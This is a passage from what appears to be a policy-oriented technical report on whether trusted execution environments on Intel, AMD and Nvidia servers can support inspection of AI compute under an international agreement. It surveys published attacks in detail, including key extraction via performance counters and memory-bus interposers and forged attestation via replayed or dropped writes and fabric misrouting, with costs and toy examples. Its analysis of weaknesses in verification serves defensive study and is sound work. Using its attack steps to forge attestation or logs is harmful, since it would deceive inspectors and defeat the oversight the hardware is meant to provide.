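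*SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study by van Schaik and others, examined how such delays affected two commercial products. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them in SGX enclaves. Its machines shared a master decryption key. On 9 August 2022 researchers disclosed two new leaks in Intel's processors. Until the operators stopped registering new machines on 5 October, eight weeks later, an attacker could still join the network with a vulnerable machine, receive the master key inside an enclave and extract it. With that key, the attacker could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began.

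The other product, PowerDVD, used SGX to protect films on home computers. Its maker could not make Intel, the computer makers and the customers update faster, and refusing every machine without the latest update would have locked out paying customers. The study attributes the security failures in both products largely to SGX's long update times. An inspectorate would face the same dilemma with a host's servers, and the host, unlike PowerDVD's customers, might have a reason to delay updates.

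### What leaks from virtual machines on AMD's servers

AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, is harder to reach this way because it stays in the Secure Processor and never passes through the main cores. Most side-channel attacks on SEV-SNP target secrets inside the protected virtual machine, or guest.

One set of attacks uses performance counters, registers that count events in the processor, such as completed instructions, and help programmers find slow code. Intel stops them while an SGX enclave runs. AMD leaves them on for SEV-SNP guests, reasoning that they reveal which code is running and that code is seldom secret. But Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) showed in *CounterSEVeillance* that the counts also reveal data. They found 228 kinds of event that the hypervisor can count while a guest runs, then interrupted the guest after each instruction to read the counters. If a signing program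 takes one path when a bit of its key is 1 and another when it is 0, these counts are enough to reconstruct the key.

The researchers recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature by Mbed TLS, an open-source cryptographic library. They succeeded with all ten keys they tried, each in less than eight minutes, on a fully patched system. The attack is passive, so the guest keeps working normally.

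SKYFALL, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads the guest's data more directly. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into its cache, and it doesn't clear it. The hypervisor reads this leftover data through a timing flaw in AMD's processors that became public in July 2025. The researchers recovered the contents of the guest's registers and a disk-encryption key. To catch the key, they altered the guest's operating system to pause at the right moment. A host couldn't alter an agreed logging program this way without changing its measurement, but the researchers say a real attacker could instead step through the guest one instruction at a time until the key appears.

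Neither CounterSEVeillance nor SKYFALL yields a VCEK. The forged attestation reports in the same news story come from Mior, a separate attack that corrupts a table in memory as the server starts.

Stealing guest data can still let an attacker falsify a record, just as capturing a log-signing key on the TPM's bus can. A logging program in an SEV-SNP guest might create a signing key pair at startup and put a hash of the public key in its attestation report. If the host extracts the private key through the counters, it can forge entries whose signatures verify against the public key hashed in a genuine report.

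The inspectorate could reduce this risk by using signing code that executes the same instructions whatever the key is. AMD leaves that work to the guest's owner. Gast and colleagues object that hardening a whole operating system this way is unrealistic, but a small logging program with one signing routine would be more manageable. Such code would help against attacks that use the counters, but less against SKYFALL, which reads registers directly.

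TU Graz, where most of the CounterSEVeillance team works, notes that cloud companies could in theory switch the counters off, but rely on them to monitor their systems. Under a treaty, the host would control that switch, so the verifier could not depend on the counters being off. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes blurring the counts instead. In its tests, attacks that had taken between 0.58 and 429 seconds would take between one day and 775.6 days, and performance fell by less than 0.09%. Those times would thwart many thieves, but a host that keeps the machine for five years can wait that long, unless the logging program changes its key often.

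Turning the counters off in hardware may not be enough either. Intel's TDX disables them when it enters a guest, but *TELESCOPE* bypasses this protection and recovers guest secrets.

### What a patch is worth to the verifier

The remedies differ in how much they ask of the host.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Private keys from two TPMs | Firmware update for Intel's TPM |
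| EUCLEAK | Private keys from a login token and a smartcard | Corrected signing code, in most cases only in new chips |
| Foreshadow | SGX attestation keys | Microcode and software updates, then new keys |
| SGAxe | SGX attestation keys | Microcode in a BIOS update, then new keys |
| CounterSEVeillance | Guest keys and one-time passwords | Hardened guest code; AMD planned further protection for the counters |
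| SKYFALL | Guest registers and a disk key | Microcode and platform firmware |

The flaws behind Foreshadow, SGAxe and SKYFALL are in the silicon. The updates work around them but can miss a case, as SGAxe showed, and only a new processor removes the cause. In September 2026, *Business Cat* (2026) described new side channels in the AMD features that share out cache and memory bandwidth among guests. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD classes these leaks as outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, so it doesn't treat them as something to fix.

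A host can't easily skip an update and pretend to have installed it, because Intel's and AMD's chip-specific keys change with the version. But it can extract a key before installing the update and use it until the verifier stops accepting the old version. A stolen log-signing key may stay useful for longer, because the host can sign backdated entries after the update if the inspectorate still accepts late logs.

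The host may also have a legitimate reason for delay. AMD's microcode for SKYFALL is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November, the month the attack became public. The Hacker News reports that customers must then get the BIOS update from their server maker. In the meantime, an inspectorate must either reject records from every affected server or accept records that a known attack could have falsified. If the server maker belongs to the host state, the state also has some control over the length of the delay.

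Updates can't protect against a flaw that only the host knows about. Two academic teams independently reported Foreshadow to Intel, on 3 and 23 January 2018, and the public learned of it that August. If they found the same flaw within weeks of each other, an intelligence agency with more staff could plausibly have found it too, and would have had no reason to tell Intel. The inspectorate would struggle to detect such an attack afterwards. Neither Foreshadow nor SGAxe leaves traces in ordinary system logs, and Van Bulck and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the operating system could probably alter those logs anyway.

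For EUCLEAK, there is usually no update for an inspectorate to demand. Roche expects most affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. An inspectorate could refuse the affected TPM models and ask for new ones, but it would then have to verify that the new chips contain the corrected code. Roche declined Infineon's offer of a corrected TPM to test, because the fix would be hard to confirm without the source code.

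## Stealing signing keys by watching encrypted memory

Microcode updates can fix a leak inside the processor, but a server's encrypted data travels to and from its memory chips over exposed wires. Current servers encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext every time. In 2025, researchers used this repetition to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

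### What Intel gave up to protect a terabyte

The first SGX processors, made for PCs, had stronger memory encryption. Every time the processor wrote an enclave's data to memory, it mixed in a number it had not used before, so the same data looked different each time. It also stored an authentication tag to detect changes, and kept a tree of version numbers, with the top on the chip, so that nobody could restore an old copy unnoticed. The protected area was small. According to Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, the largest on any Intel processor was then 128 megabytes, of which enclaves could use 93.5.

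Cloud servers needed far more than 128 megabytes of protected memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, that each additional level of the tree protects eight times as much memory. Going from 128 megabytes to a terabyte would therefore take five more levels. The tree takes up memory, and the processor must fetch parts of it when it reads protected data. Programs that used a lot of protected memory already ran slowly for this reason. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on software defences, also notes that storing a fresh number for every write doesn't scale to gigabytes.

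Intel therefore left the tree out of its server processors and switched to AES-XTS, an encryption method developed for disks. Johnson and colleagues had already acknowledged the limits against physical attack that Intel's 2026 paper repeats. The encryption doesn't protect integrity or prevent replay, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the encrypted data no more than once. Intel had described this weakness in print four years before WireTap and TEE.fail exploited it. *SecScale* (2024), an academic proposal for a different server design, also identified repeated ciphertext as a side channel.

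In return, customers got large protected memories with almost no loss of speed. Intel measured a slowdown of at most 2.2% in tests based on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Server SGX supports up to a terabyte of encrypted memory, according to a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) about their TEE.fail attack.

### A codebook for every address

AES turns a block of 16 bytes into another block of 16 bytes. AES-XTS first derives a number T, called the tweak, from the physical address of the block, and then computes

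C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the encrypted data (the ciphertext), E_K is AES with the key K, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Because of the tweak, if a host moves an encrypted block to another address, the processor decrypts it to garbage. But the formula contains no counter or random number, so a given value at a given address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same.

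Intel calls such a scheme a codebook in its 2026 paper on memory protection. Memory travels in 64-byte lines of four blocks each, and an attacker can compile a separate dictionary for each block. AMD's servers encrypt in a similar way. Asad and colleagues report that AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit keys with its Genoa processors. A longer key doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to find it.

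For example, suppose a program repeatedly writes 0, 1, 2 or 3 to one address. An attacker has already watched it write each of these values, knowing each time which value it was. The ciphertexts below are invented, and real ones would have 32 hexadecimal digits.

| Ciphertext seen on the memory bus | Value it stands for |
|---|---:|
| 9c41 | 0 |
| 27e8 | 1 |
| d05b | 2 |
| 6a13 | 3 |

The program now signs a log entry. It works through the secret number k two bits at a time and writes each pair of bits to that address. The attacker sees 9c41, 27e8 and 27e8 on the bus. Even without the table, the attacker can tell that the last two pairs are equal. With the table, the attacker decodes the three values as 0, 1 and 1, so k is 0 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 1 = 5. This is the k of the first toy signature in the previous section, where it revealed the private key, 7.

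The attack works only on data with few possible values. If the program filled the rest of the block with fresh random bits at each write, the attacker would almost never see the same ciphertext twice.

### Reading k from one signature

To sign with ECDSA, a program multiplies a public point on a curve by a secret number k. A common shortcut is to compute a table of small multiples of the point in advance. The program then works through k a few bits at a time and looks up the multiple for each group. Anyone can calculate what the table contains, so only the order in which the program uses the entries is secret.

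Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to build a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts. As the program signed, they matched the ciphertext of each entry it used against the dictionary, and each match gave them the next few bits of k. They recovered the key from a single signature by Intel's attestation software, whereas the timing attack on Intel's firmware TPM had needed many.

Constant-time signing code, which executes the same instructions whatever the key is, helps against the attacks on AMD's performance counters. But it can make attacks on the memory bus easier, because it often writes a result to the same address whether or not the result has changed. For example, the program might write the old value again if a secret bit is 0, which leaves the ciphertext unchanged, and write a new value if the bit is 1, which changes the ciphertext. An attacker can then read the bit by comparing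 two successive ciphertexts, without compiling a dictionary. *Cipherfix* (2022) calls this a collision attack, and *Obelix* describes constant-time programs as particularly vulnerable to ciphertext attacks.

The first attacks of this kind needed no special hardware. AMD let the hypervisor read its guests' encrypted memory, on the assumption that ciphertext was useless without the key. *Cipherfix* recounts how researchers used this access to extract keys from constant-time code in SEV-SNP guests. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the memory controller from returning a guest's ciphertext to other software. A guest can require the feature before it starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is active.

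Ciphertext hiding stops software from reading ciphertext through the memory controller, but an interposer can still read it on the wires between the controller and the memory chips. Asad and colleagues' statement that ciphertext hiding removes the side channel on current processors is therefore true only for software attacks. Even a genuine report that ciphertext hiding is active doesn't show an inspectorate whether someone is listening to the bus.

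### Why the price fell from $170,000

Before 2025, companies that relied on TEEs could dismiss such attacks as practical only in a laboratory. According to Chuang and colleagues, several argued that physical attacks needed controlled conditions and expensive equipment, which earlier research had priced at around $170,000.

The figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who in 2019 put an interposer between the motherboard and a memory module of a computer with SGX. Its memory used the older encryption, so the researchers could learn nothing from repeated data. They instead watched the memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted, and worked out most of the sensitive data that a spell checker and a database program were handling.

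They had also surveyed the market for instruments that could record a memory bus. One cost $170,000 to buy, and two others rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Later writers quoted the $170,000 figure, which was the purchase price of the most expensive instrument in the survey. A state could have afforded to buy it, but an attacker could also have rented a slower one for $6,500 a month.

The expensive instrument could record continuously at full speed. Lee and colleagues calculated that logging all the data on a common DDR4 memory bus produces almost 18 gigabytes a second, which would fill the instrument's 64 gigabytes of storage in less than four seconds. An attacker who wants a signing key needs much less data, because only a few blocks matter, and only while the program is signing.

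Chuang and colleagues took advantage of this. They built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts bought on online marketplaces, and recorded the signals with outdated logic analysers not designed for this work. They also controlled the operating system, so they could choose which part of memory to watch and start recording at the right moment. The price fell because old instruments had become cheap and because control over the victim's computer made up for the instruments' limitations.

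### Which keys the researchers took

WireTap, the first of these attacks, targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers slowed the memory bus, recorded its traffic and controlled the enclave by flushing the processor's cache. They then extracted the machine's attestation key, which signs SGX quotes. This took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

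TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. TEE.fail also attacked AMD's Zen 5 servers, but obtained a different kind of key.

| Attack | Target | Key taken | What the key is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Attestation key | Signs SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | PCK | Certifies the attestation keys behind SGX and TDX quotes |
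| TEE.fail | An application in an SGX enclave | The application's own private key | Gives access to the application's master key |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Signing keys of OpenSSL inside a guest | Sign whatever the guest signs |

On Intel's servers, SGX and TDX rely on the same PCK, so a host that has it can certify attestation keys of its own and sign quotes for either system on any computer. A stolen attestation key allows forgery only until the verifier rejects that key, whereas the PCK can certify a replacement. (Theft isn't the only way to obtain a PCK. Johnson and colleagues mention that Intel keeps a copy of the root key from which each processor derives it.)

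Intel's attestation system gave the Intel machine the status "UpToDate", which means that a platform has all current security updates. An inspectorate that checked the certificates and the firmware version would have found nothing wrong. Intel answered Foreshadow and SGAxe with microcode and new keys, but it told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption. Replacing the keys alone would achieve little, because the host could extract the new ones in the same way. An inspectorate could refuse the affected processors, but this would exclude nearly every server TEE on sale when the researchers wrote.

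On AMD's servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its signing code was constant-time and ran inside a protected virtual machine with ciphertext hiding. They did not extract the VCEK, which never leaves the Secure Processor and so never crosses the memory bus. A host that uses TEE.fail against an AMD server can therefore forge log entries signed with a key in the guest's memory, but not an attestation report.

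The attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that SGX.Fail had already exposed, shows why better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough. The network keeps a master key in the enclaves of its member machines. The researchers could have used the PCK to attest a fake member and request the master key. Instead, they read a private key directly from Secret's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation software.

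TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's graphics processors, which do most AI work, although the researchers took no key from them. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that Nvidia's attestation reports aren't tied to the virtual machine that uses the processor, so someone who can already forge TDX quotes can present a genuine Nvidia report from another computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with a language-model application, which passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. For an agreement on AI, secure Nvidia keys therefore don't help much if the host can forge the attestation of the machine that contains the chip.

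### Adding randomness in software

Programs can protect their secrets by adding random data to what they write. Intel warns that adding a random value once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The value must change with every write, which takes extra storage. TEE.fail suggests placing a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data, according to Goodin. Counters would then take up half of the memory protected this way.

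That would be too wasteful for a large AI model, but a logging program could do it for its signing key alone. This would be worthwhile on an AMD server, where an attacker watching the memory bus already can't get the attestation key. The protection would still be incomplete, because when a guest stops to let the hypervisor run, the processor saves its registers in encrypted memory, and the logging program can't control how. On an Intel server, the host could still steal the PCK even if the inspectorate's program hid its own key, because Intel, not the inspectorate, writes the enclave that holds the PCK.

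### What the attacks still require

The published attacks depend on conditions that would hinder an ordinary thief. WireTap needed a slower memory bus. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments, describes a bus throttled to about 1,333 million transfers a second, half the normal rate of a common type of DDR4 module. A customer might notice that a rented server had slowed down, but a host can announce maintenance, slow the server until it has extracted the key, and then restore the original speed. A later quote signed with the stolen key would show no sign of the slowdown.

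The attacker also has to control the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to activate SGX or TDX on these servers. With DDR5, that makes 16 channels, and the TEE.fail equipment can watch only one. The researchers worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the modules, then modified the operating system so that the enclave's important data passed through the watched channel. They also had to force those data out of the processor's cache, since data that stay in the cache never appear on the bus.

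A burglar would have to break into the software as well as the building, but a host already runs the operating system on its own servers. The inspectorate could look for the modification by asking for a TPM quote that also covers the host's operating system. But a host willing to put an interposer on the memory bus could also reset the TPM and replay the measurements of an approved boot.

The remaining obstacle is the bulk of the logic analyser, because someone who carries one into a guarded server hall will attract attention. The TEE.fail team built one version that fits in a 17-inch briefcase and another that is larger. Goodin points out that attackers who operate the servers don't need stealth and can use the larger one. They can also remove it afterwards, because the stolen key works without it.

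Goodin calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". The three minutes can't include building the equipment and learning how a new server model lays out its memory, which would probably take specialists much longer. A host with thousands of identical servers would need to do this only once, though it would still have to visit each Intel server whose PCK it wanted.

### Guards who work for the attacker

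In response, AMD said in a statement quoted by Goodin that modern data centres have "multiple layers of security beyond SEV-SNP". Nvidia also pointed to physical controls in data centres. Intel said that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would significantly increase what customers pay to own and run their servers.

Guards can stop an outsider or a lone employee, but relying on them means assuming that the people who control the building want the attack to fail.

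Suppose instead that a ministry orders a cloud company to misreport what some of its servers are doing. A technician takes one out of service, logs a memory fault as the reason and wheels the server to a workshop. The guards check the technician's badge and let them in, and the camera footage of the work goes to the company's own archive. If WireTap's timing applies, the company has the attestation key in less than an hour and can return the server to its rack. If a foreign inspector arrives unannounced that afternoon, the guards can keep the inspector waiting at the gate.

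In this case the building's security makes the attack easier, because it gives the attacker privacy. Goodin raises a milder version, in which a government uses a valid subpoena to make a cloud company attack its own TEEs, and notes that it is unclear whether a government could do this. That uncertainty matters to the company's customers, but it matters much less under an agreement between states, because the verifier has to assume that the host government can give orders inside its own territory.

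Some companies have responded to the attacks by checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that confirm a processor is in a reputable cloud facility, or that accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. These checks help a blockchain whose members might otherwise run a machine somewhere unsecured, such as a basement. They do little for an inspectorate, which already knows that the server is in the data centre of the host, the party with a reason to attack it.

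The disagreement is partly about what TEEs are for. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he found it surprising that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Some sellers encourage the same expectation. Goodin found Nvidia advertising protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false.

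## Forging measurements by replaying, redirecting or dropping memory writes

A host that can't steal a signing key can still change the measurement that the key signs. Intel and AMD both keep a protected virtual machine's launch measurement encrypted in ordinary memory until someone requests a quote. If the host replaces that value, genuine hardware signs a false measurement, and the quote still contains the verifier's random number and a valid certificate chain. TEE.fail did not extract AMD's signing key, the VCEK, but researchers have forged AMD's attestation reports several times by tampering with the stored measurement.

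### Old ciphertext still decrypts

Encryption stops an outsider from reading memory, but it doesn't let the processor check when the data was written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from adding a line, the owner later unlocks the notebook, reads the previous line and takes it for the latest.

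An authentication tag on each piece of data in memory doesn't prove that the data is fresh, meaning the latest version written. An attacker who restores an old value can also restore its old tag, and the two still match. To detect this, the processor needs a version number that the attacker can't roll back. The first SGX processors had one, but current Intel and AMD servers don't.

Suppose a server stores the running guest's measurement at one address. As in the earlier examples, the approved logging program has the measurement 969 and the doctored one has 522. The ciphertexts are made up.

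| What the host does | Ciphertext at that address | Measurement the processor reads |
|---|---|---:|
| Starts the approved program and copies the ciphertext | 7be2 | 969 |
| Stops it and starts the doctored program | 10fd | 522 |
| Writes the copied ciphertext back | 7be2 | 969 |

The inspectorate asks for a report. The processor decrypts 7be2 to 969 and signs that value. The host never learned the encryption key. It did have to run the approved program briefly, but under an agreement it would have a copy of that program anyway.

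The last row is the difficult one because the processor's access rules forbid the hypervisor from writing to that address. An attacker must either get around those rules or stop the newer value from reaching memory. *CacheWarp*, a software attack from 2024, stopped the newer value while it was still in the processor's cache, where new data are held before being copied to memory. The attack interrupted an SEV-SNP guest and made the processor discard those data, so the guest carried on with old values. This worked regardless of what software the guest ran.

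### Two addresses for one memory cell

BadRAM, which researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published in December 2024, required about $10 of equipment. When a server starts, each memory module reports its size to the firmware, which accepts it. The researchers altered this information so that a module reported more memory than it had.

For example, a memory module with 8 cells could report that it has 16. The processor then sends it four-digit binary addresses, but the module uses only the last three digits. Address 3 is 0011 and address 11 is 1011, so both lead to the same cell. If the rules bar the host from address 3, it can use address 11, which they don't block, to copy the ciphertext of an approved measurement and write it back later. The researchers forged SEV-SNP attestation reports this way.

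Intel and AMD responded by checking for such double addresses, or aliases, at every boot. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, evades this check by creating aliases after it has finished. The attack uses an interposer that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. The interposer is inactive while the server starts. The host then switches it on, and it changes addresses on their way to the module so that two of them again lead to the same memory cell. According to Keysight, the researchers could read and write the contents of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

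If Battering RAM were installed, an inspectorate would still receive a genuine AMD report that the firmware had completed the alias search. The report would be accurate but useless for ruling out aliases, because they would appear after the search.

KU Leuven wrote that the attack leaves no trace, and that an attacker might reach a motherboard through maintenance staff or large-scale state surveillance, among other routes. AMD planned no mitigation. A firmware update might not have helped much, because the researchers said a defence would require a fundamental redesign of the memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025).

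### A write that never arrives

Battering RAM's address trick is impractical on DDR5, the memory in current servers, because DDR5 sends commands in a different format. For about a year, a host with new servers could use TEE.fail's equipment to listen to the memory bus but had no published way to interfere with its traffic.

De Meulemeester and colleagues closed that gap in September 2026 with DDRop, an interposer that drops individual writes without changing their addresses. It corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then suppresses the error signal that would have alerted the processor. The old contents stay in memory, and the processor later reads them as if they were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first such attack to break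 the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

The parts for one system cost $159 when the researchers built ten. That excludes research and assembly labour, and the research was surely the larger expense. But the team has published its designs and software, so a host would not have to repeat most of the research.

The board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, so defenders can no longer detect the attack by looking for a slowed memory bus. The attacker needs physical access only once, to fit the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software on the host. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion by a government as one way an attacker could get that access.

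### How DDRop produces a false TDX quote

Page tables translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into physical memory addresses, and so determine which parts of memory it can reach. On a TDX server, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages these tables for protected virtual machines, keeping them encrypted and outside the hypervisor's control.

Whenever the module adds a page to the tables, it first overwrites that memory with empty entries. DDRop drops this protective write, which leaves in place old ciphertext that the host chose and arranged to be there, but the module still treats the page as empty. The old ciphertext decrypts to valid entries, which give a virtual machine belonging to the host access to any physical address in the server. The researchers found this step fully deterministic.

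One of those addresses leads to the control data that the TDX module keeps about this virtual machine, including its launch measurement. The module encrypts this data with the virtual machine's own key. The processor applies the same key when the machine writes to that address, so the machine can write any plaintext value there.

In the toy example, the host starts the doctored logging program, has it change 522 to 969, and requests a quote. The TDX module reports 969, and the inspectorate receives a valid quote for a program that isn't running. Unlike in the replay above, the host doesn't need to start the approved program first. It only needs to know 969, which anyone can calculate from the agreed software.

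### Why the stronger integrity mode doesn't prevent this

By default, TDX uses logical integrity mode, which relies only on access rules and cannot check whether the contents of memory have changed. In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor uses the virtual machine's key to compute a check value for each line of memory, so the check fails if someone writes to the line under a different key.

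In the default mode, the researchers also attacked a virtual machine that was not their own. They lacked its key, so anything they wrote into its control data decrypted to random bits. But one bit of that data controls whether the machine is in debug mode, and random data sets it half the time. Once an attempt succeeded, the hypervisor could request the machine's decrypted memory. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

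| What the host does with DDRop | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Switches another party's virtual machine into debug mode and reads it | Works | Prevented |
| Gives its own virtual machine a false launch measurement | Works | Works |

For a cloud customer, the first row matters most, since the customer's secrets are in the victim's memory. Cryptographic integrity does improve security there. Under a treaty, however, the host wants to misreport a machine that it started itself, under a key that the processor applies on its behalf. The check value is correct because the right machine wrote the data. An inspectorate could still insist on the stronger mode to protect the keys inside an approved logging program, but that mode would not show whether the approved program was running.

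On AMD's servers, DDRop's interposer can make an SEV-SNP guest continue with old memory contents, through the functions the hypervisor uses to move protected memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe a forged measurement only for TDX, but old contents alone could still damage a record. Suppose a logging program keeps the number of its latest entry in memory, and the host rolls that number back from 4,118 to 4,117. The program would presumably sign a second entry 4,118, and the host could then show the inspectorate whichever entry it preferred.

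### Fabricked: writes sent to the wrong place

Some attacks have defeated AMD's attestation reports without an interposer. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric, which carries reads and writes to memory and to devices such as graphics cards. Part of the routing depends on what is plugged into the motherboard, so AMD lets the motherboard's firmware configure that part.

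This was reasonable while everyone trusted the firmware, but SEV-SNP treats the firmware as untrusted because the cloud company controls it. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the firmware and the hypervisor could still influence the routes, while the Secure Processor's design still assumed that its writes would arrive.

The most important of those writes set up the table that records who owns each page of memory. On a server with a terabyte of memory, the table takes up about 4 gigabytes, too much to fit on the chip, so it is stored in ordinary memory. Some of the table's own entries block the hypervisor from writing to it, so nothing protects the table until the Secure Processor has filled in those entries.

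In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde altered the firmware so that it left the network's routes unlocked. While SEV-SNP was starting, their modified hypervisor redirected the table's addresses to a part of the network where no device answered, so the network discarded the Secure Processor's writes. The Secure Processor reported success, but memory still held the table that the hypervisor had put there in advance.

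The attack needed two faults. The Secure Processor didn't check that the firmware had locked the routes, and the network applied the routing rules for devices to the Secure Processor's writes before the rules for memory. The second fault doesn't affect writes from the main cores. The researchers couldn't establish whether it is a hardware bug or a deliberate design that was documented incorrectly.

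A host that controls the table can write to the page where the Secure Processor keeps a guest's launch measurement and settings. AMD encrypts this page but relies on the table alone to keep others from changing it. The researchers started a harmless guest and recorded its measurement. They then started a malicious guest and swapped in the recorded value shortly before that guest requested its report. The swap worked every time. The Secure Processor generates a new encryption key for these pages at each boot, so a host would presumably have to record the measurement again after a restart, which a script could do.

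The researchers also put a guest into debug mode after it had passed attestation. As on TDX, each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, so an attacker should need two attempts on average. Over 1,006 trials, the researchers needed an average of 1.97 attempts, and the mean time was 1.59 milliseconds. A guest that attests only at the start can't detect the change. An inspectorate could therefore hold an accurate attestation report for an approved logging program, even though the host read the program's signing key a moment later.

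The redirection added only 223 lines to Linux, and the debug attack added 226. Most of the work went into finding out how the undocumented parts of the firmware and the network behave, and that work is now public.

Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would stop a tenant or a junior technician from installing an altered version. The researchers bought a board without this restriction. SEV-SNP does not check whether a board has the restriction, and cloud companies often use motherboards of their own design. A state could also tell a domestic server maker to sign the altered firmware.

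### Mior and the read-back check

Mior, which a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, corrupts the same table through a different flaw. It is unrelated to Fabricked's fix and also works on firmware from before that fix. The team redirected the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. According to The Hacker News, the team chose a graphics card because it believes that the Secure Processor reads its values back to check them, and a graphics card can return them. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table, remained uninitialised.

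Firmware might catch some of the writes that DDRop drops by reading each value back, if it read from memory and not from its cache. Mior shows how an attacker who can also supply the value returned by that read can defeat this check.

The team then enabled debugging on a guest that had it disabled, and read and wrote the guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, it copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest. From then on, the malicious guest's attestation reports described the harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, so requiring that setting would not have protected a verifier from them.

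*Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, even though it requires a plug-in device. The distinction hardly matters for AI servers, which already contain many such devices. The evidence comes from a single processor, an AMD EPYC 9135, which is a Zen 5 chip. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine whose firmware it could change.

Some of the same researchers had earlier corrupted one of the table's entries during initialisation to bypass attestation, in *RMPocalypse* (October 2025). *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) instead attacked freshness inside the processor. The newest version of some data may exist only in a main core's cache, so the Secure Processor normally checks that cache before using the copy in memory. A hypervisor could change a setting to disable this check. The Secure Processor then used old data, which let the host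 forge the page containing the guest's measurement. The attack succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors tested and required neither altered firmware nor physical access.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* also lists BreakFAST, which redirects the Secure Processor's writes to other components on the chip to take over the network's configuration. That makes at least five published attacks from researchers at ETH Zurich since October 2025. The overview argues that the network has too many interdependent settings to test exhaustively, and the attacks published so far support this. An inspectorate that required every patch would still have to expect more attacks.

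### AMD's patches, and who hears of a flaw first

AMD treats these software attacks, unlike interposer attacks, as flaws to fix because the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware are untrusted in its threat model.

| Attack | What the host must control | Shown on | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and firmware | Zen 5 | Server updates released in November and December 2025 |
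| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as within scope; advisory issued |
| Mior | Hypervisor, firmware and a plug-in device | Zen 5 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The scale gives a lower score to flaws that require administrator rights, which the host always has under a treaty. The bulletin says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but it also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* takes those updates as a sign of wider exposure. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* lists fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors as affected by Staleus.

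The Fabricked bulletin lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in an attestation report for each processor series. Enforcing this minimum blocks Fabricked because the VCEK changes with the firmware version.

Physical attacks seldom get a firmware fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an exception, a flaw that might let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD considered the flaw out of scope but fixed it in firmware anyway, as an extra layer of defence. Firmware can't, however, give the memory encryption a freshness check that the hardware lacks.

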